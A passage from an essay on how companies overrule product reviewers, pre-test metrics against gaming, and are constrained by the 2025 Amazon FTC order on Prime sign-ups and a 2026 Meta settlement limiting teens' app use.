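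People who notice a problem need the authority to act on it. According to the FTC, internal Amazon documents described subscription driving as "a bit of a shady world" and leading customers into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". The designers who wanted a clearer page had no control over it, so these warnings did not block anything. OpenAI also overruled its testers, but it has since promised to let concerns like theirs block a release.

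Managers have an understandable reason to overrule reviewers, who are often wrong even when they are useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 releases would do serious harm, and reviewers object to 60% of those and 10% of the others. They stop 12 harmful releases and 98 harmless ones, so almost nine out of ten objections are mistaken. A manager who looks only at that error rate will stop listening to the reviewers. But their veto is worth having if a harmful release does more than about eight times as much damage as a needless delay.

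Reviewers can also be biased. Senior executives at Facebook reportedly made exceptions for powerful people when enforcing its rules, and any reviewer may confuse personal taste with the interests of users. It would help if reviewers recorded their objections before seeing the test results, and if anyone who overruled them had to give reasons in writing. A company can't do this for 100,000 tests a year, so it has to reserve the process for sensitive changes, such as those that affect children or people's money.

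Judgment takes less effort when a company uses it before adopting a metric. Manheim recommends *pre-gaming*, in which people imagine how they would raise a proposed metric without serving its purpose. Such an exercise should produce a list like Gomes's ways to increase queries. It might have taken an afternoon, and it would have shown Google the problem with the metric before anyone had a target to meet. Manheim cautions that people often run these exercises badly.

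### Court orders that limit design

Courts have taken some design choices out of A/B testing. Under the 2025 Amazon order, Prime's sign-up process must include a clear button for declining, and that button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping." According to the FTC, Amazon must also clearly disclose the price, when and how often it will charge customers, whether the subscription renews automatically, and how to cancel. Customers must be able to cancel the same way they joined, without difficulty, cost or delay.

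Amazon can still measure how many sign-ups it loses because of the clear button for declining Prime, but it may no longer respond by removing the button. Katten's *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement* notes that the order applies to the company for ten years and to the two executives for only three. Amazon must also pay for an independent supervisor, who monitors the refunds but not the design of the pages.

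The Meta settlement changes more of the product. A judge signed it on August 26, 2026, the day the states announced it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Unless a parent agrees to loosen the rules, users under 18 will get at most two hours a day across Meta's apps, no access to most features between midnight and 6 a.m., and no like counts. Meta must also show them pauses by default after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. Instagram's leadership had once refused to turn on a much milder reminder, even for new 13-year-olds, because of the harm to core metrics.

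The agreement's drafters seem to have anticipated some ways Meta could game the two-hour limit. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward it, which might tempt Meta to favor clips stitched together or padded with silence. The agreement doesn't exempt either kind. When teenagers reach the limit, Meta can't suggest that they switch to messaging, long videos or another of its apps.

The daily and overnight limits last five years. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube become subject to equivalent rules, the limits will tighten to an hour per app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta's commitment will extend to ten years. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals, but its argument is reasonable, because a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open another app.

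Meta can still optimize much of the product. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the agreement does not restrict infinite scroll. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's data, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states may have to keep the reports confidential. The payments also do little to change the incentive. Meta will pay at most about $17 billion over ten years, which averages less than 1% a year of its 2025 revenue, reported as $201 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses, so it is too early to know whether they work.

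The settlement also relies on its own metrics. If Meta uses a commercial method to estimate ages, then within a year it may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. The 10% limit is also a chosen margin, and it could leave up to 100,000 of every million 16- and 17-year-olds without the time limits. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta could meet that target with quick automatic replies and not remove anything harmful, so the auditor will need to read some of the replies.
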